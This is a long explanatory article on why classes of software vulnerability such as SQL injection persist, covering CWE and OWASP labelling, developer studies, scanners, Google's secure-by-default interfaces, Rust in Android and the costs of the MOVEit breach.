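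Labelling seems to be improving. Labels that MITRE discourages made up 10.19% of those in the top 25 classes in 2024 and 5.42% in 2025, which MITRE calls a marked improvement. The improvement is probably real, but the measure somewhat overstates it. Three fewer discouraged classes made the list in 2025, and labels for a class that drops out of the top 25 are no longer counted, even if analysts still use them.

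Language models may help with the rest. MITRE used one in 2025 to suggest more specific labels, and it sometimes used technical details in linked documents that a human would have missed. But Summers told Help Net Security that a model trained on bad labels repeats them faster, and that models tend to infer the cause from the damage, as inexperienced people do.

### The case for a shared vocabulary

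The best argument for catalogues, guidelines and training is that a firm can't tackle a class of flaw until it can recognise one. They don't repair any code themselves. In 2008, attackers used a single SQL injection string to compromise a large number of web servers running many different programs. Somebody had to fix the vulnerability in each program, but all of them were SQL injection flaws, so the same lesson applied to each.

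The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose a firm labels its last 200 security bugs and finds that 60 are CWE-89. That count gives it a reason to replace the way its programs query the database, which reading 60 separate tickets would not have done. Summers recommends roughly this, starting with the most frequent or most harmful patterns. The method works equally well for software that a firm writes for its own use, which never receives a CVE number.

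Other people's tools and rules also depend on the catalogue. Scanners use it to name what they find. AdaCore's *CWE*, a page in the manual for the CodeSonar scanner, specifies which CWE version the product uses. When MITRE changed the catalogue's data format in October 2026, it released a parallel version 4.21 in the old format so that programs reading the catalogue would not have to change at once. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, built CWE numbers into a standard for measuring the security of source code. CISA's notice about the 2025 ranking, which Jarzombek forwarded with his complaints about it, advises purchasing managers to use the list as a benchmark when they evaluate vendors. Buyers need a shared name for a flaw to ask two suppliers about it.

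Terminology is still a problem. Summers points out that "authentication" and "authorization" have no universally accepted definitions, and that people use "memory leak" to mean several different things.

Programmers who have never opened CWE may well know the OWASP Top 10, a much shorter list of web application risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has published several editions of the list since 2003. In *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, Muhammad, Poll and Vranken call it great for awareness but "only a first step". They distinguish it from a proper standard such as OWASP's ASVS, a set of security requirements for checking applications.

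MITRE's cross-references show that SQL injection has been in every edition of the OWASP Top Ten from 2004 to 2025. It belongs to the category "Injection", which ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. These ranks are no better a guide to progress than MITRE's. The category is also about as broad as CWE-74, so a developer who remembers only the ten headings knows that injection is a risk but not how to prevent it. OWASP explains how to prevent SQL injection in a separate "cheat sheet".

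A catalogue can't make anyone act on it. Jarzombek suggested that the CWE website should explain how to avoid the five oldest recurring classes and list tools for finding them. The CWE-89 entry already has long sections on prevention and detection, although it mostly names kinds of tool rather than products. Jarzombek follows CWE closely and still asked for advice that is largely there already, so a programmer with a deadline is unlikely to come across it by chance.

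Knowing about the class isn't enough either. MITRE's CWE-89 entry on SQL injection includes examples from a firewall's administration page, an authentication library and a vulnerability management tool. The companies behind these products had presumably heard of SQL injection. Summers accepts that weakness patterns won't disappear unless decision-makers set aside engineering time for them, because the security staff who respond to attacks can't do that work alone.

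### Experiments with developers

The best-known experiments on whether developers write safe code unprompted are about password storage. A site should never store passwords as plain text, and most people who have studied computer science have heard why.

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2018) asked 40 computer science students to complete the registration feature of a website. They told only half of the students to store the passwords securely. Fourteen of those 20 students attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 who weren't given the instruction.

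Students in a laboratory know that no real passwords are at stake, and some said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a company. In 2019 the same research group therefore hired freelance developers online for a similar task (*"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"*). Like the students, the freelancers didn't store passwords securely unless asked. A 2020 replication, *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students*, used developers employed by companies in Germany. They did better than both the students and the freelancers, but explicitly asking for secure storage still made a significant difference.

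These results show two separate problems. A difference in knowledge can't explain the gap between two and 14, because the researchers assigned the students to the groups and taught neither group anything. Most of the students who ignored security could presumably have attempted it if asked. But six of the 20 who were asked still didn't attempt it, and a course or a better manual might have helped them. A catalogue helps with neither problem unless the developer has already thought of security and consults it.

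Documentation matters once developers look at it. In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar and colleagues (2016) asked 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, to write security-related code under time pressure. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only books, and a third only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The fourth group could use anything.

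The developers with only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those with the official documentation or books, but those with the official documentation wrote significantly less code that worked. Developers usually notice at once when code doesn't work but may never notice that it is insecure, so under a deadline they will tend to choose the quick answer. Acar and colleagues also found that only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow discussions their participants had opened contained secure code. Many programmers now ask an AI model such questions instead, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

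Good evidence on whether training reduces flaws is harder to find. A convincing trial would randomly assign working developers to a course or to no course, then count the flaws in the code they shipped over the following year. It would need many developers, because serious flaws are rare in any one person's work. It would also need a firm willing to leave half of them untrained.

The closest substitute is a study of a secure-programming contest. In *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make*, Votipka and colleagues (2020) examined 94 programs written for the contest by teams with some security experience. The participants knew that other teams would attack their code, so they were aware that security mattered. Even so, 78% of the programs contained a flaw that came from misunderstanding a security concept, while only 21% contained a simple mistake.

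The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show that the participants' earlier training was useless. Without it, they might have done much worse. The study does show that experienced programmers with a strong incentive still leave many flaws. Contest programs are small and have far fewer places to miss, so the low share of slips is weak evidence against Kern's point about overlooked places. Google, which has a very large body of code, came to see training as not enough.

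Studies of professional practice offer advice more often than they test it. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies from 2010 to 2025 that had collected data directly from people in the industry. These studies mostly offered guidelines, recommendations and lessons learned. Fewer evaluated a particular tool or approach in a working company.

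### What code scanners find and miss

If developers forget to think about security, a program could check their code for them. A static analyser reads source code without running it and looks for signs of known flaws. To find SQL injection, it typically marks the places where outside input enters the program (sources) and the places where the program does something dangerous with data (sinks), then searches for a path from a source to a sink. In a login page that inserts the visitor's name into a query, the name box is a source and the database call is a sink. If nothing on the path between them makes the name safe, the analyser reports the path.

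The scanner can report safe code and miss real flaws. A programmer might pass a customer number through a home-made function that rejects everything except digits. That is safe, but the scanner may not recognise what the function does and may report the line anyway. Or the firm's programmers might fetch their data through an in-house library that builds the SQL internally. If the scanner can't read the library's code, it can't detect that the data comes from a database, and it misses a real flaw. MITRE describes both kinds of error in the CWE-89 entry.

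Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, provide the broadest survey of code analysers so far. They identified 246 analysers from 6,661 papers published up to the end of 2024. Together, these analysers can detect 161 CWE weaknesses, about 17% of the 956 now in the catalogue. This percentage understates their coverage a little, because the catalogue also includes hardware flaws and abstract headings that no code analyser could be expected to find.

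Most of the analysers concentrate on a few famous classes, especially injection and memory errors. A lack of tools is therefore a poor explanation for the survival of SQL injection, though it might explain the survival of less famous flaws. More worryingly, the flaws these analysers detect are rarely exploitable, so a developer who fixes every one may not make the product much safer. Hermann and colleagues also found that researchers mostly tested their analysers on small collections of code they had assembled themselves, which makes it hard to predict how well a tool will work on other products. The survey excluded detectors that rely purely on machine learning, so its findings don't extend to the AI systems that have recently begun to find bugs in large numbers.

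False alarms do more damage than their rate suggests. Suppose a product has 1,000 database calls, of which ten are vulnerable. A scanner that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 5% of the safe calls sounds excellent. Yet the developer receives

```
real flaws reported  = 9
false alarms         = 0.05 x 990 = about 50
share that are real  = 9 / (9 + 50) = about 15%
```

In an invented example, roughly six out of seven warnings about a flaw are wrong, and false warnings are similarly common whenever the flaw is rare. A developer who checks the first dozen and finds one or two real problems reasonably learns to put off the rest.

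Practitioners in the studies that Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed also complained that security tools were hard to understand, configure and fit into their existing work. They were short of time and of people with security expertise, and often nobody was sure whose job it was to decide about a vulnerability. A more accurate scanner would reduce the false alarms but would not solve most of these problems.

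The compiler warning about format strings avoids nearly all of these difficulties. It is rarely wrong, programmers already run the compiler, and the usual fix takes less time than deciding who should make it.

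## Why do secure-by-default frameworks prevent what advice does not?

A compiler can warn about `printf(name)` because the mistake is visible in a single line. It has less information when a program sends a query to a database, because the query is a string, and a string doesn't record where its parts came from. Text that a programmer wrote looks the same as text that a visitor typed. Google redesigned its database interfaces so that the compiler can distinguish the two and rejects a program that joins a visitor's input into a query.

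An interface like this is secure by default, meaning that its ordinary use is safe and using it unsafely takes a deliberate step. Google calls the general method Safe Coding. Kern has written the fullest case for it, and blames many old flaws on people who know the rule but miss a place to apply it.

### Kern's argument

*Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) begins with an imaginary extension cord that has a plug at each end. It would carry current, but anyone who plugged one end into the wall before connecting the other would leave live prongs exposed. A warning label would do little good. Real cords avoid the hazard by having a socket on one end.

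The argument about software runs roughly as follows:

1. A large program uses a risky interface, such as a database function that accepts any string, in hundreds or thousands of places.
2. Each use is safe only if a programmer judges correctly whether the data is safe there.
3. People sometimes get this wrong, including people who understand the rule.
4. Reviewers and testing tools catch some of the errors and miss others.

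Some flaws will therefore reach users, however good the advice. Kern concludes that the likelihood of vulnerabilities is "an emergent property" of the developer ecosystem, meaning the languages, libraries and tools people use to write and release software. If that is right, a firm that wants fewer flaws should change that ecosystem.

A program can have more risky places than database calls. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a helper function that looks up widgets by joining a search condition, written in SQL, into a query. The program contains only one database call, inside the helper, but code throughout the program calls the helper, and any of those calls can let an attacker in. A programmer who uses the helper may not realise that its argument ends up as SQL.

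The third premise is hard to dispute. Carelessness may not be the main problem, since misunderstandings were far more common than slips in the secure-programming contest that Votipka and colleagues studied. But this matters less to Kern's remedy than to a training course, because an interface that rejects joined strings prevents SQL injection whether the programmer has never heard of it or knows all about it but is tired.

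Kern slightly overstates the case by placing the root cause in the developer ecosystem "rather" than in human mistakes, because a flaw needs both a risky interface and somebody who misuses it. The better reason to concentrate on the interface is that a firm can replace a function once, whereas it has to keep reminding thousands of people.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a programmer makes a dangerous mistake in one use out of a thousand, and that the mistakes are independent, so that an error in one place makes an error elsewhere neither more nor less likely. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of uses, then

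```
chance of at least one flaw = 1 - (1 - p)^n

1,000 uses:  1 - 0.999^1000 = about 63%
5 uses:      1 - 0.999^5    = about 0.5%
```

A hypothetical developer who makes the right decision 999 times out of 1,000 would be doing well in most kinds of work. At that rate, a program with 1,000 risky uses is still more likely than not to contain a flaw. If the firm confines the risky operation to five places and has experts review them, the chance falls to about one in 200.

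Advice and review help. Training that halved the error rate would lower the 63% to about 39%. If reviewers then caught four out of five of the remaining errors, the figure would be just under 10%. A company with 200 such applications would still expect about 19 to contain a flaw. To lower the risk from 1,000 uses to the 0.5% risk from five, programmers and reviewers together could let through only one error per 200,000 uses.

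Real mistakes are not independent. A programmer who has misunderstood the rule will probably break it everywhere, and colleagues may copy the result. Suppose ten programmers each write 100 of the uses, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting all 100 wrong. The chance that the program contains any flaw is about 1%, but a program with any flaws has at least 100. The average is still one flaw per program, because an average doesn't depend on whether the errors are linked. The argument for having fewer risky places therefore holds even though the 63% figure assumes independence.

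The calculation also treats the five reviewed uses as no more error-prone than the others. They may well be harder to write, since they have to handle whatever the rest of the program passes to them. A mistake in shared code can also expose every application that relies on it. But the experts can read five pieces of code much more closely than 1,000, and one repair protects every application that updates to the new version.

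### Making the compiler enforce the rule

Google's remedy starts with an invariant, a property that a system must keep in every state and for every input. Kern's invariant for SQL is that wherever an application queries a database, it must build the query text only from trustworthy pieces and pass all untrusted values separately as bound parameters.

This requires much more of the firm than the usual advice to use bound parameters. Someone who has given that advice and had a reviewer look for violations has followed common practice, but still can't show that the property holds everywhere, so by Kern's standard the job isn't finished.

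A compiler can't check whether text is "trustworthy", so Kern instead requires that the query contain only text that developers wrote in the program itself. This condition is simple enough to check automatically, though it also rules out some harmless queries, such as one that includes a visitor's name after correct escaping.

The check relies on data types. A type is a category such as "number" or "string", and in many languages the compiler rejects code that passes a value of one type to a function that requires another. Google created a new type, `TrustedSqlString`, for query text that meets the condition. In simplified form, with a shorter name, the design looks like this:

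```
type TrustedSql          // other code cannot create or alter one directly

literal(text)            -> TrustedSql   // only text fixed in the source code
join(TrustedSql, TrustedSql) -> TrustedSql

query(TrustedSql, values...)             // runs the query
```

A programmer can now try to look up a visitor by name in three ways:

```
query(literal("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?"), name)
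    // compiles

query("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    // error: an ordinary string is not TrustedSql

query(literal("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"))
    // error: this text is not fixed in the source code
```

The design works because every `TrustedSql` value comes either from `literal`, and so contains only the developers' own text, or from joining two earlier `TrustedSql` values. A query of any length therefore contains only the developers' text. An expert has to check this reasoning only once, for the few functions that create the type, and the compiler then applies it to every query.

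The type also covers the parts of a query that placeholders can't represent, because programmers must choose those parts from fixed pieces of SQL. If the wwwthreads developers had used such an interface, each of their four unquoted numbers would have caused an error before anyone could install the forum.

None of this helps if programmers can still call the old function, so the build tools have to block it by default, and the error message should name the safe alternative. Kern argues that this teaches people better than a compulsory course, because they get the advice when they need it and can't forget to follow it.

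Some code still needs the old function, including the code inside the new one, so Google keeps a central list of exceptions. A team that wants to use a risky function must get its module onto the list, and security experts review the code before it enters the company's shared codebase. Kern advises these reviewers to read the whole module, because a line far from the risky call can break the conditions that make the call safe.

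A firm could treat pickle in much the same way, with a check that forbids unpickling and an error message that recommends JSON. The protection would be weaker in Python than in a language such as Go because, as Kern points out, dynamic languages often protect a type's internals with little more than a naming convention.

### Typed HTML and Trusted Types

JavaScript builds much of a modern web page in the visitor's browser, which creates another opportunity for XSS. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe a search page that repeats the visitor's keyword. The page's script takes the keyword from the web address and assigns it to `innerHTML`, a property whose contents the browser reads as HTML. An attacker can put markup containing code into the address and persuade somebody to click on the link. The code then runs with the site's privileges, although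 the server never inserted it into the page. This is called DOM-based XSS, after the Document Object Model, the interface through which scripts change a page.

Wang and colleagues searched the web's technical specifications by hand for every function and property that can cause this problem. Google's compilers then rejected direct use of these functions and properties, and programmers got safe replacements that accept only special types.

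HTML needs more types than SQL, because data that is safe in one part of a page can be dangerous in another. Google has six, including `SafeHtml` for markup, `SafeUrl` for links a reader may follow, and `TrustedResourceUrl` for addresses from which the page loads code. A comment made safe to display as HTML has the wrong type for a link, so a programmer can't use it there by mistake.

A safe value can be made in several ways. A programmer can write it out in the source code, as with SQL. A sanitizer can take a visitor's text and remove anything that might run, or a template can escape the text correctly for each position on the page, provided that programmers can't turn the escaping off. If none of these is enough, a special function can convert any string, but only security reviewers can approve its use.

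This work also gave rise to Trusted Types, a web standard that moves the check into the browser. On a page that uses it, the browser blocks ordinary strings from reaching the dangerous functions:

```
box.innerHTML = keyword              // blocked: an ordinary string
box.innerHTML = sanitize(keyword)    // allowed: sanitize returns TrustedHTML
```

The browser makes this check while the page is running, so it can also catch code that the compiler never saw or that got around the compiler's rules. The drawback is that a mistake may not show up until a visitor uses the faulty part of the page. But the visitor then finds a broken search box, which is a much smaller problem than a stolen login.

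### XSS and SQL injection at Google

Google made its JavaScript checks compulsory across the company in early 2018, and Wang and colleagues studied what happened over about the next two years. Their clearest figures come from one large web application, whose team had a few tens of engineers working on its browser code. People found ten DOM-based XSS vulnerabilities there in the year before the team adopted the new interfaces, two during the year of conversion and one in the year after.

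These numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the eleven flaws would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and at least ten would have fallen in the earlier year only about once in 170 times. A more serious worry is that the team was not typical. It was one of the first to follow the new rules strictly, so it may also have improved its security in other ways at the same time.

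Across Google, DOM-based XSS made up a shrinking share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. Among the DOM-based XSS flaws that remained, a growing share came from old code that Google had exempted from the checks, even though the amount of such code was falling. If a general improvement in security had caused the drop, one would expect flaws in old and new code to decline at a similar rate. The difference suggests that the new interfaces caused much of the drop.

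According to Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year. Google reported in *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* (2024) that hundreds of complex applications built on its hardened frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. Kern's article puts the remaining number "in the low single digits" and attributes some of it to old code that was exempted. The two figures don't quite match, but either would be very small for hundreds of applications.

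Google Photos, which its developers built on these frameworks from the beginning, had never had a reported XSS vulnerability. In Google's core products, some of which are much older, XSS fell by 90% over a decade.

Google began redesigning its main database interfaces in 2013 to prevent SQL injection. In late 2025, Kern wrote that the hundreds of applications using them had gone more than a decade without a reported case. Some flaws may have gone unreported, but Google pays outsiders to find vulnerabilities and has paid them millions of dollars for XSS alone. If SQL injection flaws were at all common, somebody would probably have reported a few.

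The rules were not much of a burden. Google's programmers submitted about 10,000 changes involving JavaScript each week. In the early months of the rollout, the security team received an average of fewer than eight requests for exceptions a week. After an initial campaign, it answered about one question a week on the internal forum. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of the company's JavaScript files were exempt from any of the checks.

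### Memory-safe languages in Android

Google has applied the same reasoning to memory errors, with the programming language itself as the safe interface. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that the program never uses memory it has already released. In an example from *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a developer notices that a program never releases certain objects and adds a line to release them, believing that nothing will need them again. But another part of the program, perhaps written by a different team, still uses one of them, so the new line creates a vulnerability in code that nobody changed.

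In Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, the compiler handles this. It tracks how long each object will exist and rejects a program in which a reference might outlast its object. When a program reads from a list, Rust also checks that the position is inside the list. Code that needs to get around these rules must go in a block marked `unsafe`, which shows reviewers where to look, as Google's exception list does.

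The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

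Most of Android's existing code was still in C and C++ during this decline. Kern takes this as a sign that a firm can gain a great deal by protecting new code, without first converting all its old code.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android's roughly five million lines of Rust had one known potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Even with five more flaws, the Rust density would be 1.2 per million lines, still about 800 times lower than the C and C++ figure. The age of the code is a better reason for caution, because researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++. This probably makes Rust look somewhat safer than it is, though it would be surprising if it explained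 most of the difference.

The one flaw was an overflow in the `unsafe` part of an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it. The allocator turned the overflow into a crash, which helped the team find the mistake. About 4% of the Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, and after the near miss Google began preparing more training on how to write them. Training is therefore still useful here, but only for the small part of the code where the compiler can't prevent such mistakes.

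Rust, the safer language, did not slow the team down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which removes some obvious sources of bias. But the comparison was not randomized, and some C++ changes may have been harder because they had to fit into older code.

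Memory safety is also only one part of security. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes one month's fixes, including one for a critical flaw that let attackers run code remotely without any action by the user. The total covers flaws of every kind, so it can't show whether memory errors have continued to decline, but it does show that Android still needs many repairs.

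### Limits of the method

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Google, and much of it from the people who designed the method. They have data that outsiders lack, and they acknowledge some of the evidence's weaknesses. For example, Wang and colleagues admit that they could not run a controlled experiment at Google's scale. Kern makes the stronger claim that Safe Coding is the only approach that can greatly reduce these flaws at scale. This amounts to saying that Google tried training, review and testing and still had too many flaws, which is useful to know but doesn't show how another company would fare.

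Google is also unusually well suited to this. Most of its programmers share one code repository and one set of build tools, and somebody must review every change. Wang and colleagues list these among the conditions that limit the work involved. A company whose teams each choose their own tools would have to install and maintain the checks many times over, which is one reason the method has spread slowly.

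Converting old code takes a lot of work. The team in the case study needed roughly a year to clean up most of its violations, and Kern says that the initial investment can range from modest to "very significant". Converting everything at once would have forced Google's engineers to stop developing new features, so when Google introduced a check, it automatically exempted the code that already broke the rule. Teams then rewrote that code or waited for it to go out of use. New programs got the protection immediately, but an attacker could still look for flaws in the old ones.

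Exceptions are another weak point. Wang and colleagues call the function that turns any string into a safe value a kind of backdoor. At Google, a separate team decides who may use it, and with fewer than eight requests a week, the reviewers can take their time. At a small firm, the person who approves an exception may be the one who asked for it, on the day before a release. If this happens often, the old problem will remain wherever exceptions were granted.

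Programmers can also get around the types without asking anyone. Kern describes a function that looks up each character of a visitor's text in a table of fixed strings and joins the results. This rebuilds the text as a trusted query, and the compiler accepts it. Kern says this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code is so plainly inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. Some languages also have features that let a program alter the contents of a type that are meant to be private. Kern thinks the risk depends on how commonly programmers use those features and whether style rules and automatic checks can restrict them. Safe Coding is meant to protect well-intentioned developers from accidents, so it offers much less assurance when a firm can't trust whoever writes the code, whether a contractor, a customer or an AI agent.

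The hardest flaws for this method are those that depend on what an application is for. Consider a shop that lets customers look at their orders:

```
query(literal("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?"), id)
```

This query meets Kern's invariant, but if the program doesn't check who is asking, a customer can change the order number in the web address and read somebody else's order. This vulnerability class is called missing authorization, and it is near the top of MITRE's list.

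A framework can solve part of the problem. In the design Kern recommends, developers write rules for who may do what, and the framework applies them to every request before the application's code runs. The framework can also refuse any request that no rule covers, so if a developer forgets a rule, nobody can open the page. Reviewers then need to review the framework and the rules instead of searching every page for a missing permission check.

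People still have to decide whether the access rules are right. A shop might want customers to see only their own orders, but it also has to decide who can see an order that one person placed as a gift for another. A hospital might let only a patient's own doctors open a record, and then need an exception for emergencies. The compiler can't determine what the hospital wants, so somebody who knows has to write the rule and test it.

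## Why do safe defaults spread so slowly between firms?

SQL injection is much the same problem in every firm, unlike access rules, which a hospital has to work out for itself. Google has described its solution publicly, but copying it takes four things. Someone needs the authority to decide which tools every team uses. The firm's code has to sit in one place, or at least pass through the same build checks, so that a ban on the old database function covers all of it. Specialists have to write and maintain the safe interfaces and review the exceptions. Someone also has to pay for converting old code.

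A small vendor has some of these. If it has one product and eight programmers, the code is probably in one repository already, and the person in charge can change the build rules in an afternoon. But the vendor is short of specialists and money. Practitioners reported organisational obstacles of this kind in 40 of the studies that Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed. Some developers had no specialist to ask, and others fitted security work into the time left after finishing new features.

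A large firm that has grown by buying other companies can afford specialists, but it may still struggle to spread safe defaults. Each acquired product comes with its own programming language, build tools and habits, and no one person can change them all.

### What a small vendor can borrow

The eight programmers could never have hired such specialists, but public frameworks supply much of the same work. Django, a free framework for building websites in Python, uses bound parameters whenever a programmer queries the database through its ordinary functions, and its page templates escape text for HTML unless the programmer turns this off. React, a JavaScript library for building pages, also escapes text, and a programmer who wants to insert raw HTML has to type the name `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

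Browsers help in a similar way. A site can turn on Trusted Types by sending an instruction with each page, and the visitor's browser then does the checking. Large firms sometimes pay for such shared tools. *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design* (Hansen and Kern, 2024) announced a $1 million grant from Google to the foundation behind Rust, and money for bringing the language into the Linux kernel.

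Django still lets programmers write raw SQL, and a small vendor may have nobody to review those queries. Frameworks also help new products much more than old ones. According to *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, a 2025 paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, moving an existing product to another framework takes a long time and can mean rewriting a lot of code.

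### The cost of old code

Converting C and C++ programs to a safer language can look hopeless. Fry (2024), in *Statement and Bio of Shane Paulsen Fry*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that moving all C and C++ code in critical infrastructure to a language like Rust was "mechanically impossible" within five years. Fry cited an analyst's estimate that the rewriting would cost between $40 trillion and $70 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output. There were too few Rust programmers, and aircraft and car software also had to meet safety certification rules. Automatic conversion tools did about 5% of the work and left the rest to people.

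The cost estimate relies on a comparison with the Y2K problem, the worldwide repair of programs that stored years as two digits, so it is little better than a guess. The figure for conversion tools is also out of date, because AI models have become much better at programming since 2024. Fry is chief technology officer of RunSafe, a security vendor, and asked the government to encourage commercial products that block memory attacks without rewriting code. Still, companies had told RunSafe that parts of the change would take them eight to fifteen years, which is plausible for a firm that makes power station equipment. RunSafe moved its own code to Rust in about six months, including testing.

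The usual reply, which Android's experience supports, is that a firm can make its new code safe first. An invented example shows how this can reduce the total number of flaws. Suppose a product contains 100 undiscovered flaws. Each year people find and repair 15% of them, and new code adds 15 more, so the total stays at 100. If new code stops adding any, then

```
flaws left after 5 years = 100 x 0.85^5 = about 44
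```

The firm has more than halved its flaws by making the same repairs as before. This works only if people keep repairing the old code and customers install the repairs. A controller in a water plant may run the same C program for twenty years. The objection still holds for such devices because, as Fry pointed out, a secure update does nothing for equipment that never receives it.

It is a poor excuse for SQL injection, though. A programmer can replace a joined query with bound parameters without changing languages.

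### The economics of insecure software

Even a vendor that can afford the conversion may see little reason to pay for it. The standard explanation draws on *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that suits an average car, so the owners of good cars decline to sell, and the average quality falls.

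Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied this to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a vendor could spend $10 per customer to make its program safer, which would save each customer $30 in expected losses. Customers who could see the difference would pay $15 extra. If they can't see it, they pay the same for either product, and the vendor of the safer one earns $10 less per customer than its rival.

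Anderson also argued that the people who could prevent a loss often don't suffer it themselves, and that software markets reward vendors that enter early. Customers prefer the product that others already use, and switching to another is expensive. A vendor therefore benefits from releasing a product quickly and improving it later.

Buyers can't easily judge a product's security. They can look up its CVE records, but a long list may only mean that the vendor searches hard for flaws and reports them honestly. Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet, testifying at the same hearing as Fry, quoted government guidance against treating the number of CVEs as a mark against a vendor.

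The used-car analogy is inexact, however, because Akerlof's seller knows that the car is bad, while a software vendor often doesn't know that a particular flaw exists. But the vendor does know, or could easily find out, whether its build tools reject joined queries, and it could tell buyers if they asked.

There is less evidence that firms benefit from releasing early. Developers in several studies that Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed said their employers considered security "nice to have", and some blockchain teams cut back on audits to release features sooner. These findings show that managers believe early release helps, but not whether it does. Pressure to release early also can't explain why a product that won its customers long ago still builds queries by joining strings. A more likely reason is that the vendor would have to pay for the conversion now, and customers wouldn't notice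 any difference.

*Categorically Unsafe Software*, which Lord, Cable and Zabierek wrote while they were advisers at CISA, argues that removing whole vulnerability classes is likely to save vendors money in the long run. Urgent repairs interrupt other work, and preventing a mistake costs less than correcting it later. If this is right, many vendors are neglecting their own interests, and bad incentives are only part of the explanation. But vendors have to spend the money before they see the savings, which matters a good deal to a small company or to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results.

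### The MOVEit breach

We can check who bears the losses in the case of MOVEit Transfer, a program made by the American company Progress Software that governments, banks and other organisations use to send each other files. SecurityWeek reported that in 2023 the program contained an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2023-34362, that an attacker could exploit without logging in.

A criminal group called Cl0p was stealing files through the flaw by 27 May 2023. Progress learned of the attack on the evening of 28 May, issued a warning on 30 May and released a patch the next day. Many organisations installed the patch in time, according to a CISA official quoted in a Reuters report (republished in Insurance Journal, 2023). Progress patched two more critical flaws in June, and researchers later described another SQL injection flaw in the same product.

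Cl0p copied its victims' files and threatened to publish them, but didn't lock the victims out. The group had already attacked file-transfer products from three other companies since 2020, so the makers of such software had some warning.

By early August 2023 the security company Emsisoft had counted 597 victims of the MOVEit breach, with 39.7 million people affected. By 28 June 2024 the tally in Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* had reached 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people, though it counts some people more than once because several organisations lost their data. One company, Maximus, accounted for 11.3 million. Some victims had no dealings with Progress but used a vendor whose contractor had a subcontractor that used MOVEit.

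Nobody knows the total cost. Emsisoft multiplied the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average cost per stolen record, and got $15.8 billion, which it offered only as an illustration. An average from ordinary breaches may be far too high for one this large, but even 1% of the $15.8 billion would be $158 million.

Progress Software reports what it spends responding to such incidents, after insurance payments. Progress Software (2026) gives a separate MOVEit figure for the most recent period.

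| Period | Net cost to Progress | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to August 2024 | $4.95 million | $538 million | 0.9% |
| Nine months to August 2025 | $2.1 million | $725 million | 0.3% |
| Six months to May 2026 | $2.6 million | $501 million | 0.5% |

Insurers paid a further $3.4 million in the last of these periods. Progress had $15 million of cover, but only about $1.1 million was left by the end of May 2026, so it will have to pay most later costs itself. The breach hasn't obviously driven customers away. Progress's revenue rose from $602 million in 2022 to $978 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Progress Software Corp /MA*. But some of that growth came from buying other companies, so some lost business could be missing from this picture.

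Governments have not punished Progress so far. The Record's *SEC decides against penalizing MOVEit software maker* lists those who investigated the company: dozens of privacy regulators, at least two state attorneys general, a federal law enforcement agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets. The SEC told Progress it did not intend to recommend enforcement action, according to the company's *Progress Announces Conclusion of SEC Investigation into MOVEit* (2024). By mid-2026 other authorities had also closed their inquiries, and Progress reported no enforcement action from any of them.

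A federal court in Massachusetts is still handling the private lawsuits together. In July 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs dismissed some claims under state consumer law but let the negligence and breach of contract claims go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025). After another ruling in January 2026, the court had dismissed 23 of the 33 claims in the test cases, in whole or in part.

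The next month Burroughs dismissed every suit filed before 15 August 2023. Cl0p had not published the data by then, so those plaintiffs couldn't plausibly connect any harm to the breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026). The court has scheduled written arguments for the last months of 2026 on whether the remaining plaintiffs can sue as a class. Progress does not expect the case to end before mid-2027. It has set aside no money for losing the case because, it says, it can't estimate the amount.

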